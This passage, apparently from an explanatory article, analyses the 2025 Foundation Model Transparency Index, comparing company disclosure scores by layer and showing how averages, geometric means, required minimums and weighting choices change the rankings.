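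The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next with 72 and 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14.

The drop in the average score exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, which scored low, while the other nine averaged 49. Still, seven of those nine scored lower than the year before, and some had stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its cloud provider, but neither did so in 2025.

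A low score can also reflect a company's unwillingness to take part. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including xAI and Anthropic, mainly from public sources, and those companies averaged 25. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

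There is no 2026 edition yet. Wan and colleagues republished the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, but its scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. The scores predate the data statements that California now requires. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's public summary of training data to raise scores in future editions.

### Scores at each layer

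Wan and colleagues published results for smaller groups of indicators rather than for the four layers, but most of these groups fit one layer fairly well. The table adds up the results for these groups by layer.

| Layer | Indicators counted | Average score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | 14, on computing power, design and open weights | 30% | Nine companies named their computing provider; only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power the final training run took |
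| Evaluations | 14, on capabilities, risks and safeguards | 36% | Twelve published capability tests; none disclosed how far the tests overlapped with the training data |
| Training data | 17, on sources and contents | 26% | Five gave the size of the data; only IBM named its licensed sources |
| User communication | 14, on rules for the model and its users, and on safeguards in use | 71% | All stated which uses they allow and forbid |

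Most of the other 41 indicators cover subjects outside the layers, such as who uses the model and how the company handles incidents. A few, including three on how the company processed its data, belong to one of the layers but have no separate published results. Some of the grouping is debatable. For example, the indicators on safeguards in use partly serve companies that build on the model.

The high average for user communication is limited evidence of transparency, because most of these indicators concern policies, such as what users may do with the model, that companies have commercial and legal reasons to publish anyway. A company could earn all 14 points without telling users how often its chatbot guesses. None of the 100 indicators covers whether a rejected loan applicant gets an explanation.

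For model internals, the indicators cover the model's design and the resources used to build it, but not what the developer has learned about the model's internal computations. Anthropic therefore gets no credit at this layer for analyses like those in its system cards.

The five companies whose main model had open weights scored an average of 50 points, against about 35 for the eight with closed models. But IBM accounts for much of this difference, and without it the open developers average 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known open developers at the time, scored between 26 and 32, in the bottom half of the ranking.

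Alibaba and DeepSeek released their models' weights but disclosed little about their training data. Each earned three of the 17 points for that layer, the same as Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed. A year later, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

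### How a sum hides an empty layer

Suppose developer A scores 90 for model internals, 90 for evaluations, 5 for training data and 75 for what users are told, while developer B scores 65 at every layer.

| Method | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 65 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | about 42 | 65 |
| Lowest layer | 5 | 65 |

By the average, the two are equally transparent, although an author who wants to know whether A used her book would learn almost nothing.

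Call the four layer scores *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub> and their weights *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>4</sub>, where the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum is

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub>.

If every weight is ¼, this is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, it is

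*G* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sub>2</sub> × *x*<sub>3</sub> × *x*<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>.

A required minimum uses only the lowest score. A developer passes if

min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, *x*<sub>4</sub>) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the buyer or regulator has set.

These methods differ in compensability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, defines this as the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on some criteria with a large enough advantage on another. In a sum, a weight works more like an exchange rate than a measure of importance. With equal weights, a point gained on evaluations makes up for a point lost on training data, even if the developer has disclosed hardly any training data.

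In a geometric mean, a point is worth more on a layer with a lower score. For developer A, a point on training data is worth about 18 times as much as a point on evaluations, because 90 is 18 times 5. If A raised its training-data score from 5 to 10, its geometric mean would go from about 42 to 50. Raising evaluations from 90 to 95 would add less than one point. Either change would add 1.25 points to an ordinary average, so if that were the measure, A might as well make whichever improvement is easier.

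The geometric mean still allows some compensation. A developer with 5 for training data and 100 for every other layer would score 47, higher than a developer with 45 at every layer. The OECD handbook advises against both the sum and the geometric mean where one goal should not make up for another at all. A required minimum rules out such compensation between layers.

### What the three rules do to real scores

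The next table applies the rules to six companies. It uses the same indicators as before and gives each layer equal weight, so the averages differ somewhat from the totals Wan and colleagues published.

| Company | Model internals | Evaluations | Training data | User communication | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 86 | 100 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 86 |
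| AI21 Labs | 43 | 64 | 65 | 93 | 66 | 64 | 43 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 57 | 18 | 100 | 45 | 29 | 7 |
| Meta | 43 | 21 | 29 | 64 | 39 | 36 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 29 | 18 | 43 | 37 | 33 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 57 | 6 | 79 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

IBM comes first whichever rule a buyer uses. Anthropic beats Meta and DeepSeek on the average but falls behind both on the geometric mean, because it disclosed so little about its model's design and training. OpenAI and DeepSeek have nearly the same average, although OpenAI reported much more about its tests and DeepSeek much more about its model.

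Anyone can follow the sum, and every extra disclosure raises it, so a company with a bad record still has a reason to improve. Mistakes also have a limited effect, since one misjudged indicator changes a company's total in the index by only one point. The sum suits cases where one kind of evidence can substitute for another, such as two different tests for the same bias.

A developer can game a summed score by collecting the easiest points. All 13 companies earned the points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes to the model. A developer that wanted a better score without revealing anything sensitive could publish the remaining policy documents and disclose nothing more about its training data.

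The geometric mean makes that strategy less rewarding, but it is very sensitive to scores near zero. OpenAI earned no points on the 14 indicators for model internals, so its geometric mean is zero. If it had named its cloud provider, as it did in 2024, it would have earned one point there and its geometric mean would have jumped to about 21, though the public would have learned very little. One scoring mistake could have the same effect, so a ranking that uses the geometric mean needs more careful scoring and enough indicators at each layer.

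A required minimum for each layer is the easiest rule to defend to someone who needs a particular layer. The AI Act mostly works this way. It excuses open-source developers from some documentation, but no developer can make up for a missing data summary with an excellent safety evaluation or published weights. The threshold is hard to choose. If a buyer required 25% at every layer, only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs would pass. Meta would also pass at 20%, and only IBM would pass at 50%.

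A strict minimum could therefore leave a buyer with one supplier, whose model might not be good enough for the job. Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most computing power came from the developers that disclosed least about it, so buyers who want the most capable models would lose the most choice. A regulator can be stricter than a single buyer, because companies can ignore one customer more easily than a whole market.

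Companies can also do just enough to pass. There is a hint of this in the index, where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished close together in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If this guess about their motives is right, many developers would settle just above any threshold.

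A minimum score for a whole layer also lets strong results on some items in that layer make up for missing ones. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, which help to sell a model, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model. A developer could reach 25% for evaluations without testing for bias, so a lender that cares about unequal treatment would have to require a bias test specifically.

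Another option in the OECD handbook is to count how many criteria each competitor wins, regardless of the margin. This stops one large lead from outweighing several small deficits, but with only four layers it easily produces ties. For example, DeepSeek beats OpenAI on model internals and training data but loses on the other two.

### Choosing the weights

The handbook calls weights, including equal ones, "essentially value judgements". If each indicator counts the same, a subject with more indicators has more influence on the total. The transparency index has 20 indicators on training data and 14 on capabilities, risks and safeguards combined, so a company gains more points by fully disclosing its data than by fully reporting its tests.

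*AI Transparency Atlas* has almost the opposite emphasis. It gives 25% of the score to safety evaluations and 20% to critical risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and harm to children, but 15% to training data and 4% to architecture. A developer could publish nothing about its training data and still score 85%.

The two projects reached different conclusions about some companies. The index gave xAI 14 points and Meta 31, while the Atlas put both, among others, at around 80%. The weights probably explain part of this difference, but the projects also assessed partly different models and scored them differently. The Atlas used a search tool to find public documents, had three language models label each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and adopted the majority label.

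This method costs less than $3 for 50 models, while the 2025 index took its team a year. But Wan and colleagues' own trial of an AI agent gives some reason for caution. For each of six companies, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, and missed information that people had found on 4 to 16. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and the team often needed expert knowledge to tell the difference. A vote among three language models may not solve this, because the same passage could mislead all of them.

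The Atlas researchers had a good reason for weighting safety heavily. In a plain count, a missing test for deception lowers the score no more than a missing release date. Each of the 50 models they assessed could earn four points for documenting tests of deceptive behaviour, and together the models lost 148 of the 200 available points. The researchers acknowledge that developers could concentrate on the heavily weighted sections and neglect the others. They reply that vague statements earn less and that comparisons with other developers would expose selective disclosure. Those comparisons would have to be section by section, because a developer disclosing selectively would be aiming for a high total.

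The choice of weights can also change which developer scores higher. If training data counts for 10% and each other layer for 30%, developer A from the earlier example gets 77. If training data counts for 40% and each other layer for 20%, A gets 53. Developer B gets 65 both times. Someone who had already seen the layer scores could therefore choose weights that make A win, which is a good reason to publish the weights before scoring.

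### What a score leaves out

Both projects count disclosures, but a count does not measure whether they are true or usable. The index sometimes gives a company a point for explaining that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. This is fair to the company and better than no answer, but the buyer still lacks the information.

Companies can also learn how to answer the index's questionnaire. In 2025 the index team gave them sample disclosures for the first time, and IBM followed the samples' format in almost every answer. This made its answers easier to compare, and IBM also disclosed six things no other company did. But part of any high score may reflect the effort a company put into the questionnaire. A high score also doesn't mean the model is safe, because a developer earns the point for reporting a test whatever the result.

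Anyone who publishes a total should publish the layer scores beside it. The OECD handbook also recommends checking whether a ranking holds under reasonable changes to the weights and the method. IBM's lead holds under such changes, but Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek does not, so a buyer should not choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek on the total alone.

A buyer would do best to use two of the rules in turn. The lender would first list the disclosures it cannot do without and reject any developer that does not provide them. It could then compare the remaining developers using a weighted sum, with weights that reflect its own needs. A city buying a translation tool would write a different list and could reasonably rank the same developers differently.
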